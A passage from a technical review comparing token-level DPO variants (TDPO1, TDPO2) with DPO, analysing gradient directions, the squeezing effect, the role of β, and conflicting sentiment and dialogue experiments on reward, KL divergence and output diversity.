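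Let e_y be the vector with a one for token y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of log Σ exp(z_k) with respect to the logits is π_θ, so a rejected token y pushes the logits at its position in these directions:

- DPO: −e_y + π_θ
- TDPO1: −e_y + π_ref
- TDPO2: −e_y + (1 − α)π_θ + απ_ref

DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 all lower the rejected token's logit and raise the others, but they divide the increase differently. DPO divides it in proportion to the policy's current probabilities, TDPO1 uses the reference model's probabilities, and TDPO2 uses a mixture of the two. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the three gradient directions are also identical then.

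In the film review example, the reference model assigns "good", "fine" and "dull" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy assigns them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose "dull" occurs in a rejected response. The table gives the direction and the probabilities after a step of size 1 on the logits, ignoring the weight and β.

| | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.8, 0.15, −0.95) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) | (0.65, 0.225, −0.875) |
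| New probabilities | (0.902, 0.088, 0.010) | (0.854, 0.131, 0.015) | (0.880, 0.108, 0.012) |
| Initial growth rate of the forward KL | 0.36 | 0.225 | 0.29 |

Under DPO, "fine" drops from 0.15 to 0.088 although nobody rejected it. Its logit rises, but the logit of "good" rises by 0.65 more. That difference equals the gap between their probabilities under the policy, so the gap grows faster as it widens. Under TDPO1, the difference equals the gap under the reference model, which stays at 0.2 throughout training, so "fine" still loses probability, but much less.

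The forward KL at this position grows under all three losses. Zeng and colleagues' statement that the gradient lowers SeqKL on rejected responses is true only of the KL term's contribution. Here the preference term outweighs that contribution, so the KL term only slows the growth.

On a chosen token, DPO's direction is e_y − π_θ and TDPO1's is e_y − π_ref. If the policy already gives "good" a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.5, DPO raises its logit by only 0.01 per unit step, while TDPO1 still raises it by 0.5. Zeng and colleagues wanted to avoid this acceleration. TDPO2 uses DPO's direction on chosen tokens, so its logit increase also shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1.

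When α is large in TDPO2, the pull towards the reference can outweigh the preference signal. At α = 5, the direction in the example is (−0.7, 0.9, −0.2), which lowers the logit of "good" more than that of the rejected token "dull". This fits Zeng and colleagues' report that high values of α made the reward difficult to optimize.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use the term "squeezing effect" for DPO's tendency to shift probability to tokens that are already likely. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that an update in the direction −e_y + π_θ always lowers the probability of the rejected label y and always raises that of the most likely other label. The probabilities of the remaining labels can rise or fall, but they all fall if the distribution is very peaked. The effect is generally stronger when the rejected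 label was already unlikely before the update.

That condition is common in DPO because the rejected responses often come from other models or people. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that it also becomes more common as training proceeds, because DPO keeps lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected ones, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these fell as DPO continued. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen responses. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. By comparison, supervised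 fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

They also tried to weaken the effect by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, which raised the probability of those responses before DPO began. At that point, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Squeezing therefore seems to harm quality, although the additional fine-tuning may have helped in other ways. *SPS* (2026) reports the same concentration of probability in reinforcement learning of language models and links it to a loss of diversity.

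TDPO1 changes which token benefits. If we repeat Ren and Sutherland's argument with π_ref in place of π_θ, the alternative whose probability must rise is the one with the highest probability under the *reference model*. Suppose the policy has shifted towards "fine" and now assigns probabilities of 0.15 to "good", 0.8 to "fine" and 0.05 to "dull". A DPO step of size 1 against "dull" cuts "good" from 0.15 to 0.088 and raises "fine" to 0.90. A TDPO1 step raises "good" to 0.18 and leaves "fine" at 0.80. TDPO1 can still concentrate probability, but it follows the reference model's ranking and does not reinforce the policy's recently learned preferences.

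Another explanation of squeezing supports the same conclusion. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the effect to negative updates that grow quickly along directions in which the loss curves sharply. On a rejected token, all of the curvature in DPO's margin comes from log Σ exp(z_k), which TDPO1 removes and TDPO2 multiplies by 1 − α.

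The change in weight works against this benefit. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is easy to tell apart but its part of the gradient remains too large. The weight σ(−M) ought to shrink that gradient, and TDPO raises it whenever the rejected response has the larger SeqKL. Suppose the "dull" position, with the policy at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), occurs in the rejected response of the worked pair. Multiplying each direction by its weight gives the following results, still without β:

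| | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logit of "dull" | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Growth in the lead of "good" over "fine" | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Both versions of TDPO push the rejected token down harder than DPO does, but they increase the most likely token's lead by less. For TDPO2 at its default setting, the higher weight cancels more than half of the reduction in squeezing.

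The connection between TDPO and squeezing is an inference from the algebra. Ren and Sutherland's preference experiments used ordinary DPO, and their proof covers a single prediction. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which applies the idea to longer structured outputs, acknowledges that it assumes the transfer without proving it. In a real model, one set of parameters produces the logits at every position, so an update in one context also changes the predictions in others. A direct test would train models with DPO and TDPO until they separate the responses equally well, then compare how far the log-probabilities of the top-ranked tokens have risen.

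### Where the two responses share a prefix

Squeezing also requires the chosen and rejected tokens to follow different text. At the first position where two responses differ, both tokens have the same prefix, and the two parts of DPO's gradient combine:

(e_w − π_θ) − (e_l − π_θ) = e_w − e_l,

where e_w and e_l mark the chosen and rejected tokens. The policy's distribution cancels, and only those two logits move. Ren and Sutherland note this cancellation and limit their explanation to responses whose contexts differ.

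TDPO1 gives the same result at this position because its KL terms cancel wherever the responses share a prefix. At earlier positions, where the responses also have the same next token, neither DPO nor TDPO1 has a direct gradient.

TDPO2 behaves differently. The two KL values still cancel in the loss, but the stop-gradient blocks only one of them, which leaves a pull towards the reference of

α(π_ref − π_θ)

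at every shared position. If the policy is at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the responses first differ there, with "fine" chosen and "dull" rejected, DPO and TDPO1 both push in the direction (0, 1, −1). TDPO2 with α = 0.5 pushes in the direction (−0.15, 1.075, −0.925), so it also takes some of the excess probability away from "good".

This pull does not follow from the TDPO derivation, but it is the part of the method most like an ordinary penalty for moving away from the reference model. The total pull is much stronger for pairs that begin with the same long passage, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem with identical first steps, than for pairs that differ from the first word. The printed PyTorch function would also apply the pull to the prompt, because the function has no mask and the prompt is the same in both sequences.

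### β as a multiplier of the gradient

In all three losses, β multiplies the whole margin, so changing it scales the log-ratios and the KL terms equally and leaves their relative strength unchanged. TDPO2 uses α to adjust the strength of the KL terms relative to the preference signal. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β does change the size of the gradient for a large family of losses that includes TDPO.

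Let m be the margin before multiplication by β. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is

−β · σ(−βm).

At the start of training, m is zero and the derivative is −β/2 for both DPO and TDPO, so halving β halves the first update under plain stochastic gradient descent. The usual interpretation of β, as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, suggests instead that a smaller β lets the policy move further.

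Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, using plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β. The final divergence from the reference model was largest at an intermediate β. It was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, 0.54 at β = 0.01, and close to zero when β was very small.

A simple stopping rule accounts for this pattern. Suppose learning effectively ends once the size of the derivative falls below a tolerance τ. The margin at that point is

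m = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start to move the policy away from the reference. Above 2τ, the final margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. In these runs, τ was about 0.0006.

Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, largely cancels β's effect on the size of each update. It divides the update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which also contains β. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation fails only for very small β, around 0.00001 or less at the start of the runs he examined. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, which includes the 0.1 used by Zeng and colleagues, is far above that threshold. The division removes only a factor common to all pairs, so TDPO still gives extra weight to unequal pairs.

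In TDPO, the stopping rule applies to the margin after the KL correction. In the worked pair, DPO reaches a margin of 1.0 when the log-ratios differ by 10. If the SeqKL difference stays at 7, TDPO2 needs a log-ratio difference of 13.5 for the same margin, and TDPO1 needs 17. Unless training closes the SeqKL gap, the KL terms require a larger log-ratio difference, which may take the policy further from the reference.

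The loss does not show how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained two DPO models with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 and adjusted the learning rates to compensate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but one had diverged about three times as far from the reference as the other. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. DPO and TDPO losses are even harder to compare because they contain different terms. Equal settings of β and the learning rate do not ensure equal divergence, so a fair test has to measure the reward each method achieves at the same divergence from the reference model.

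## Sentiment experiments with a known reward

Anyone who has both the policy and the reference model can calculate the divergence between them. The reward is usually harder to measure because it stands for human taste. DPO's developers avoided this problem with a task based on IMDb film reviews. The model receives the first few words of a review and must continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to be positive, supplies the reward.

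The classifier also labels the training data. The reference model writes several continuations of each opening, and in each pair the continuation with the higher score becomes the chosen response. After training, the classifier scores new continuations from the policy. Plotting their average reward against the policy's divergence from the reference model gives the reward–KL frontier. One method beats another if it has a higher average reward at the same divergence. Comparing reward alone would favour whichever method had moved the policy further from the reference model.

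The preference data record only which continuation scored higher, so scores of 0.99 and 0.98 produce the same label as scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model, close pairs would receive mixed labels. The classifier can also misjudge a text. HackerNoon's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, a reprint of DPO's technical appendix, reports that the default models gave low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards, so the developers switched to a larger language model and a larger classifier. In this task the classifier's score is the true reward by definition, so a policy gets full credit for phrases that the classifier overrates.

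### The original experiment

Zeng and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 Large (2019, about 0.8 billion parameters) already fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. They trained it with DPO at β = 0.1, with TDPO1, and with TDPO2 at several values of α. They measured the average reward and average SeqKL every 100 steps until convergence.

Under DPO, SeqKL grew much faster on the rejected responses than on the chosen ones, and the gap kept widening. This motivated TDPO. Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO fails to control divergence on rejected responses, which makes the model's language worse and less varied. They suggest the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL may be the cause.

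A simpler explanation is that DPO's gradient on a chosen token's logit shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, while its gradient on a rejected token's logit grows as that token's probability falls. The table shows the divergence from the reference model after five steps of size 1 on the logits in DPO's direction, at a position with only two possible tokens. The calculation ignores β and the pair's weight.

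| Reference probability of the token | Response that contains it | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Chosen | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | Rejected | 2.06 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | Chosen | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | Rejected | 1.67 | 0.22 |

After the first step, the two forward KLs for the likely token are almost equal, at 0.012 and 0.014. The large difference develops later, as one push fades and the other grows. When the reference model writes both responses, most of their tokens are fairly likely under it, so one would expect a widening gap even without mode-seeking. In a real model, an update at one position also affects others, so these sizes are only illustrative.

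TDPO2 kept the SeqKL on chosen and rejected responses closer together than DPO did. TDPO1 controlled the gap less well, because its gradient raises divergence on chosen responses. Both versions achieved a better frontier than DPO, and TDPO2's was better than TDPO1's. Zeng and colleagues attribute TDPO2's better frontier to its balance between the two SeqKL values.

They also tried α = 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. Larger values controlled SeqKL more tightly but made the reward harder to optimize, so they used α = 0.5 in their later experiments. In the text, they report no values between 0, which gives DPO's loss, and 0.5. The experiment supports a moderate correction over a strong one, but it does not show that 0.5 is the best value.

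### Which KL divergence the plots show

TDPO's loss contains forward KL, but the main plots probably show reverse KL, even though the captions define the SeqKL gap with the formula for forward KL. Zeng and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for forward KL versions of the frontier and the SeqKL curves, which would be duplicates if the main plots already showed forward KL. They also present the frontier as a test of how well each method optimizes the KL-penalized reward, whose penalty is a reverse KL.

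| Plot | Direction given in the paper | Most likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's SeqKL on chosen and rejected responses, in the introduction | Forward, in the caption's formula | Reverse |
| Reward against KL, in the main text | None | Reverse |
| SeqKL curves and gap for all methods, in the main text | Forward, in the caption's formula | Reverse |
| Frontier, curves and gap in the appendix | Forward | Forward |

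The first version of the paper, which Zeng and colleagues posted in April 2024, has the same formula and the same sentence about the appendix, so the mismatch was not a late editing error. The code printed in the final version does not resolve the mismatch, because it computes forward KL for the loss but does not produce the plots.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how to interpret the motivating observation. In the two-token example, the likely token has much higher divergence in both directions when it is in the rejected response. For the unlikely token, forward KL is higher on the rejected response, but reverse KL is five times higher on the chosen one. If the introduction plots reverse KL, it shows an imbalance in a quantity that TDPO's loss does not contain. The forward KL plots in the appendix directly check whether the added terms work as intended.

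### A second experiment with many values of β

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) repeated the task in *SparsePO* to test a method that learns how much weight to give each token's reward and KL. They used the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and classifier as Zeng and colleagues. They trained policies with DPO, both versions of TDPO and several other methods, using 17 values of β from 0.01 to 20. Every 100 steps, they generated one continuation per test prompt from each policy and recorded the average reward and the average KL over whole responses.

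TDPO1 reached higher rewards than DPO, but at larger divergences. TDPO2 allowed slightly more divergence than TDPO1 and did not reach higher rewards. The second experiment is therefore consistent with the first in showing that TDPO1 can reach higher rewards than DPO, but it contradicts the finding that TDPO2 improves on TDPO1.

The higher reward is also weaker evidence for TDPO1 than it appears, because it came with more divergence and may only reflect a point further along the same reward-divergence frontier. Zeng and colleagues had reported higher reward at low divergence, which is a stronger result.

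DPOP, which adds a penalty to DPO to keep the chosen response probable, strongly limited divergence but got lower rewards than the other methods in the comparison. SimPO, whose loss has no reference model, reached rewards similar to TDPO1's. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that limiting divergence keeps a model close to its original domain but does not guarantee better rewards.

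They also mapped the KL at each token of one chosen review. Under TDPO2, most tokens stayed close to the reference model, although TDPO2's own continuations diverged slightly more than TDPO1's. A single example with rescaled values is weak evidence, but it fits a limitation of TDPO. The penalty acts directly only in contexts from the dataset, while the frontier in this experiment is measured on text that the policy writes.

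### Why the two experiments might disagree

The choice of β is probably the most important difference. Zeng and colleagues mention only β = 0.1, so each of their curves appears to follow one setting through training. A method that suits that setting will look better than one that needs a different β. Using the same β for DPO and TDPO does not remove the problem, because the two methods can still reach different divergences.

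The second experiment is the fairer comparison on this point because its sweep lets each method use its best settings. However, a frontier keeps only the best of many measurements, so it tends to include lucky ones. SimPO had more chances at a lucky result than the other methods because the team also tried two values of a second parameter. Neither team describes repeated runs with different random seeds on this task, so small differences between frontiers may be noise.

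The horizontal axes may also measure different things. Christopoulou and colleagues measured KL over whole responses sampled from the policy. Zeng and colleagues used average SeqKL but do not specify in the text which responses they averaged over for the frontier. If they sampled from the policy and used reverse SeqKL, the two measures have the same average and the axes match. If they used responses from the dataset, TDPO2 had an advantage, because its loss directly lowers SeqKL in the contexts of rejected responses. Its points could then move left on the plot without any change in what the policy generates.

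The preference data may be another cause. Christopoulou and colleagues took their data from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, who had prepared them for another variant of DPO, with openings of 5 to 8 tokens. The original DPO experiment used openings of 2 to 8 tokens, according to HackerNoon. This difference probably matters little, but a mismatch between the labels and the reward could matter more. The main text of *SparsePO* describes labelling the pairs with the same classifier that later measures reward, while the appendix describes a ready-made dataset. Unless that dataset used the same classifier, or the team relabelled it, the policies trained on preferences that differ slightly from the reward shown in the plot.

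The teams also used different values of α. Christopoulou and colleagues set it to 0.7 and attribute this choice to Zeng and colleagues, whose text gives 0.5. In the example pair from the gradient analysis, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the correction to the margin from 0.35 to 0.49. The larger α might have limited TDPO2's reward, since Zeng and colleagues had trouble at α = 1 and above. But it should also restrain divergence more, so it does not easily explain why TDPO2 diverged further than TDPO1.

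The two teams may have trained with different losses. Christopoulou and colleagues describe their method as equivalent to TDPO when every token has full weight, but their printed formula reverses the signs and direction of TDPO's KL terms. It subtracts the chosen response's KL from the margin and adds the rejected response's. Training with this formula would encourage divergence on rejected responses, the opposite of TDPO's aim. The error may exist only in the printed formula, and their description of the TDPO runs does not make clear whether it was also in the code.

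The second experiment makes it much less certain that TDPO2 has the better frontier, because that ranking did not hold with the same model, the same classifier and a wider choice of β. It does not refute the first experiment, since the two differ in so many other ways.

### Balance as a goal or a by-product

TDPO2's smaller SeqKL gap is weak evidence that balance is useful, because TDPO2's loss includes the gap, so training should be expected to reduce it. Whether the reduction helps depends on whether a good policy should have a small gap.

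Under the ideal policy, a rejected response can have a much larger forward SeqKL than the chosen one. In the earlier example with two-token responses, the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the rewards of aa and ab are 2 and 0. If the rewards of ba and bb rise from 1 to 3, both beat aa and ab. After the token a, the ideal policy still changes the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.881 and 0.119, because the next token affects the reward. After b, it changes nothing, because ba and bb are equally good. So when a response starting with b is preferred to one starting with a, the rejected response has the larger forward SeqKL, by 0.434.

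This holds both for the optimum of the RLHF objective and for the one-step policy from which TDPO derives its loss. Both policies diverge from the reference policy where the choice of the next token matters, whether or not the response as a whole wins the comparison. A gap can therefore be part of the correct solution, in which case forcing it to zero would make the policy worse. The existence of a gap does not by itself indicate a problem, though a gap that grows without limit under DPO may.

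The α sweep also suggests that balance itself does not improve the frontier. Larger values of α gave tighter control but made the reward harder to optimize. If balance improved the frontier, tighter control should have helped, at least until the gap was nearly closed. This evidence is not conclusive, because a policy that learns slowly might still earn a good reward for the small distance it has moved.

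In the second experiment, TDPO1 did at least as well as TDPO2, although Zeng and colleagues had found TDPO1 worse at balancing divergence. Christopoulou and colleagues did not report the SeqKL gap for either version, so the balance may also have changed in their runs.

Two other effects of TDPO2 could explain an improved frontier without any benefit from balance. Its gradient pulls the policy towards the reference model in the contexts of rejected responses, and its changed margin gives more weight to some pairs. An experiment could separate these effects from balance by removing the chosen response's SeqKL from TDPO2's loss and keeping the penalty on the rejected response. The pull would remain, but the loss would no longer compare the two divergences. If this version matched TDPO2's frontier after a full search over β and α, the comparison would be unnecessary.

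The task also limits how far the results apply. GPT-2 Large is small and old by current standards, the continuations are film reviews, and the reward measures only sentiment. Christopoulou and colleagues describe the task as somewhat trivial, since the fine-tuned model already seems able to identify the words that matter for sentiment. The quality of a dialogue response or a program depends much less on a few words, so penalties on individual positions may have different effects there.

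Finally, neither frontier measures variety. Two policies can have the same divergence on a plot of reward against KL even if one is much more varied than the other. Suppose the reference model gives "good", "fine" and "dull" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that gives each word a probability of one third and a policy with probabilities of 0.685, 0.189 and 0.126 both have a reverse KL of 0.07. The reference has an entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, of 1.03. The first policy is more varied, with an entropy of 1.10, and the second is less varied, at 0.84.

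## Dialogue experiments and the measurement of diversity

The claim that TDPO preserves diversity rests mainly on one dialogue experiment. Zeng and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset, in which people chose between two answers to the same request, on topics ranging from academic questions to life advice. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the chosen answers to obtain the reference model, and then trained a separate policy with each of four losses.

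The measure of diversity was the predictive entropy of 25 responses to each test prompt, drawn with nucleus sampling. At each step, this method discards the least likely tokens and samples from the rest, which here held 95% of the probability.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

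Forward KL in f-DPO raises entropy but lowers accuracy, while TDPO2 has the highest entropy and the highest accuracy. TDPO1 achieves most of TDPO2's entropy gain over DPO but almost none of its accuracy gain. Even with 8,000 test pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about half a point, so TDPO1's lead of 0.65 points over DPO could easily be due to chance.

### What the accuracy figure counts

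Zeng and colleagues describe accuracy as that of generated responses relative to the chosen ones, but they give no formula, and the code in their appendix covers only the loss. DPO software usually uses the word differently. BOINC AI's *DPO Trainer*, a manual for one such program, defines accuracy as how often the chosen response's reward, β times its log-ratio, exceeds the rejected response's. The figures in the table fit this definition, under which guessing scores 50%. If Zeng and colleagues used it, accuracy measures how well a policy ranks existing answers and only indirectly how good its own answers are.

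For TDPO, the definition does not specify which score to compare. Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of −6 and a SeqKL of 5, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −8 and a SeqKL of 12. The chosen response's log-ratio is higher by 2, so comparing log-ratios ranks the pair correctly. TDPO1 also subtracts the SeqKL difference of 7, which makes its margin −5 before multiplication by β and ranks the pair wrongly.

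The DPO baseline is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues had run almost the same experiment for f-DPO, with the same base model, dataset and sampling method.

| | Accuracy, Wang et al. | Accuracy, Zeng et al. | Entropy, Wang et al. | Entropy, Zeng et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.19% | 59.43% | 12.25 | 3.196 |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.30% | 54.71% | 13.01 | 4.708 |

The two teams nearly agree on the accuracy of forward KL but differ by almost 8 points on DPO. The earlier DPO result is only 0.14 points below TDPO2's. If ordinary DPO can reach 67% in this setting, the table shows a gain for TDPO2 in entropy but not in accuracy.

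Chance may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues probably tested on 256 pairs, because all six accuracies they report for this experiment match, to within rounding, a whole number of correct answers out of 256 (172 for DPO and 139 for forward KL). A test of that size gives a standard error of about 3 points. The training settings may also differ. Zeng and colleagues list a default learning rate of 0.000005, five times the default in the original DPO paper, whose configuration Wang and colleagues followed. A high learning rate can move a DPO-trained model too far from the reference model, which could lower both its accuracy and its entropy.

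### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 was the judge in two further tests. In one, it compared the policies' responses to the HH test prompts with the chosen responses in the dataset. DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 each won at least half of the comparisons at a sampling temperature of 0.75. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is; values below 1 favour likely tokens.) Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that both versions of TDPO align well with human preferences, but they do not argue from it that either version beats DPO.

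The second test, MT-Bench, does favour TDPO2. It has 80 two-turn questions on eight subjects, including writing and mathematics. GPT-4 compared the dialogue models' answers in pairs, and TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the reference model, DPO, TDPO1 and a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The win rate is better evidence of quality than the accuracy figure because it is based on generated text. With only 80 questions, though, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

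A win on MT-Bench also shows only that a model beat its opponent, and the opponents here were weak. Wang and colleagues print an answer about molecular biology in which one of their 2.8-billion-parameter models repeats a sentence about ribosomes over and over. GPT-4 still preferred this answer to the PPO model's because the PPO model's was less accurate.

Their results give another reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of quality. DPO was slightly more accurate than f-DPO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL, but GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model on MT-Bench. If the test set had 256 pairs, the difference in accuracy was a single pair.

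### Entropy and distinct answers

Entropy treats every difference between texts as equally important, so it can be lower for a model with two different good answers than for models with only one. A model that gives two quite different good answers equally often has an entropy of 0.69 over whole responses. A model that always gives the same answer, in eight equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 2.08. A model that gives one good answer 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of a thousand kinds of nonsense has an entropy of 1.02.

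Zeng and colleagues do not report response lengths or specify whether their entropy is an average per token or a total per response. If it is a total, longer responses tend to score higher. If it is an average per token with natural logarithms, 3.196 corresponds to a choice among 24 equally likely tokens at each step, and 4.915 to a choice among 136, which would be worryingly random for fluent dialogue.

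Wang and colleagues must have calculated something different, because their values are above 12. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the entropy of one next-token distribution cannot exceed 10.8 with natural logarithms. A different logarithm base cannot be the only difference, because it would multiply every value by the same factor, and their figure is 3.8 times Zeng and colleagues' for DPO but 2.8 times for forward KL. The calculations or the trained models must differ in some other way.

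Other measures compare the sampled texts. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses to a prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more diversity. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Both can rate differently worded answers as diverse even when they make the same point. Some researchers therefore also compare embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) or count the answers that a judge considers different in substance.

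These measures can move in opposite directions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After training, a score based on word sequences had risen from 0.413 to 0.514, which suggests more variety, but the diversity of meaning had fallen from 0.220 to 0.192. The number of substantially different answers changed little, from 4.01 to 3.88. A rise in entropy like TDPO's could likewise occur without any gain in the diversity of meaning.

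### The missing baselines

Zeng and colleagues do not report the reference model's entropy, so we cannot tell whether TDPO preserved diversity or added randomness. If that entropy was 5, TDPO2 kept nearly all of it and DPO lost a third. If it was 3.5, DPO stayed close to it and TDPO2 made the model's output much less predictable than the human-approved answers it was first trained on. They also report no repeated runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

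They also do not show DPO at other sampling temperatures, although raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied text from a trained model. The f-DPO experiment gives some idea of how much temperature matters, because Wang and colleagues sampled the same models at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Self-BLEU, DPO | Self-BLEU, forward KL | Distinct-2, DPO | Distinct-2, forward KL |
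|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.062 | 0.093 |
| 1.0 | 0.880 | 0.834 | 0.151 | 0.210 |
| 1.4 | 0.798 | 0.757 | 0.657 | 0.708 |

At every temperature, forward KL gives more variety than DPO. But DPO at temperature 1.4 is far more varied than forward KL at 1.0 on both measures, and raising the temperature requires no retraining. Much of that extra variety may be nonsense, but the team did not report quality at each temperature, so we can't tell. A fair comparison would plot quality against diversity for each method over a range of temperatures and check whether TDPO's curve lies above DPO's, but the table in the TDPO paper has only one point per method.

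The same applies to β. In the two-token example used for the derivation, TDPO's ideal policy at β = 1 has an entropy of 1.22 and DPO's has 1.16. DPO with β = 1.18 also reaches 1.22, with a higher average reward than TDPO. Higher entropy at an equal β may therefore just mean that one method optimizes less strongly for reward.

### Forward KL as a penalty

TDPO's claim assumes that forward KL preserves diversity, and the main evidence for this in preference training comes from f-DPO. Wang and colleagues tested six divergences on the HH dialogues. Forward KL had the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy, while reverse KL had the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy. Jensen–Shannon was close to reverse KL, and three intermediate divergences were closer to forward KL in entropy. Forward KL also gave the highest entropy on film reviews, and reverse KL gave the lowest.

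These results confound the direction of the KL divergence with the strength of the regularization. Under forward KL, f-DPO's reward is −β · π_ref/π_θ, which starts at −β and stays below zero. Making the chosen response more likely therefore adds at most β to the margin, while making the rejected one less likely can add much more. If the chosen response's log-ratio stays at zero and the rejected one's falls to −5, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 14.7 and the pair has practically no further influence on training. In ordinary DPO the margin is 0.5, and the pair keeps a gradient weight of 0.38. At the same β, forward KL can thus reach a low loss with a much smaller change to the model. A policy that has learned little would have both low accuracy and a diversity close to the reference model's.

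GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the premise itself. The contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering comes from fitting a model that is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a target with many modes under either direction of KL, so what matters is whether the target has many modes. In reinforcement learning, the target is the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty. With a reverse KL penalty, it is the reweighted reference model from which DPO starts. With a forward KL penalty, it is

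π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving f-DPO's reward formula for the policy gives the same expression, so the analysis covers f-DPO as well.

They also prove that the gradient of the penalized objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target, at least while the policy produces only texts that the reference model can produce. Minimizing a forward KL towards the ideal policy would amount to supervised training on that policy's samples, which nobody has. Penalizing the forward KL from the reference model is a different procedure and does not guarantee that the policy covers all the good answers.

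The two formulas can be applied to preference data. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the reference model gives them equally often, and β is 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives B, the less popular answer.

| Share of people who prefer A | B under reverse KL | B under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 62.2% | 0.67% | 9.0% |
| 73.1% | 0.005% | 4.8% |

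Both ideal policies turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, so DPO's objective itself reduces variety, even with perfect training. The strength of the KL term can matter more than its direction, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. In the last row, reverse KL with β = 0.5 gives B 11.9% of the time, more than forward KL does with β = 0.1. Direction still matters at a given β, because the probability of B falls exponentially as the difference in reward grows under reverse KL, but only roughly in inverse proportion under forward KL.

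When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy under either direction of the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the reference model writes one answer nine times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, for any penalty weight β, however small.

The experiments show more collapse than this theory predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The ideal policy would have kept the original proportions, so training itself must have removed some of the variety.

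Their remedy keeps the penalty unchanged and raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the ideal policy. On the chat prompts, this method gave 4.62 substantially different answers with forward KL and 4.14 with reverse KL, compared with 3.88 for RLOO. Forward KL also scored higher on the other two diversity measures, although the differences are within the margin of error.

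The 2025 version states that mode coverage depends primarily on factors other than the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that the type of penalty, its strength, the reward and the reference model jointly define the target. This fits the numbers above better.

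### Direction, strength and data in later studies

Most later work on this question concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. This work is relevant to DPO because the penalized objective is the same, but none of these studies trains on preference pairs.

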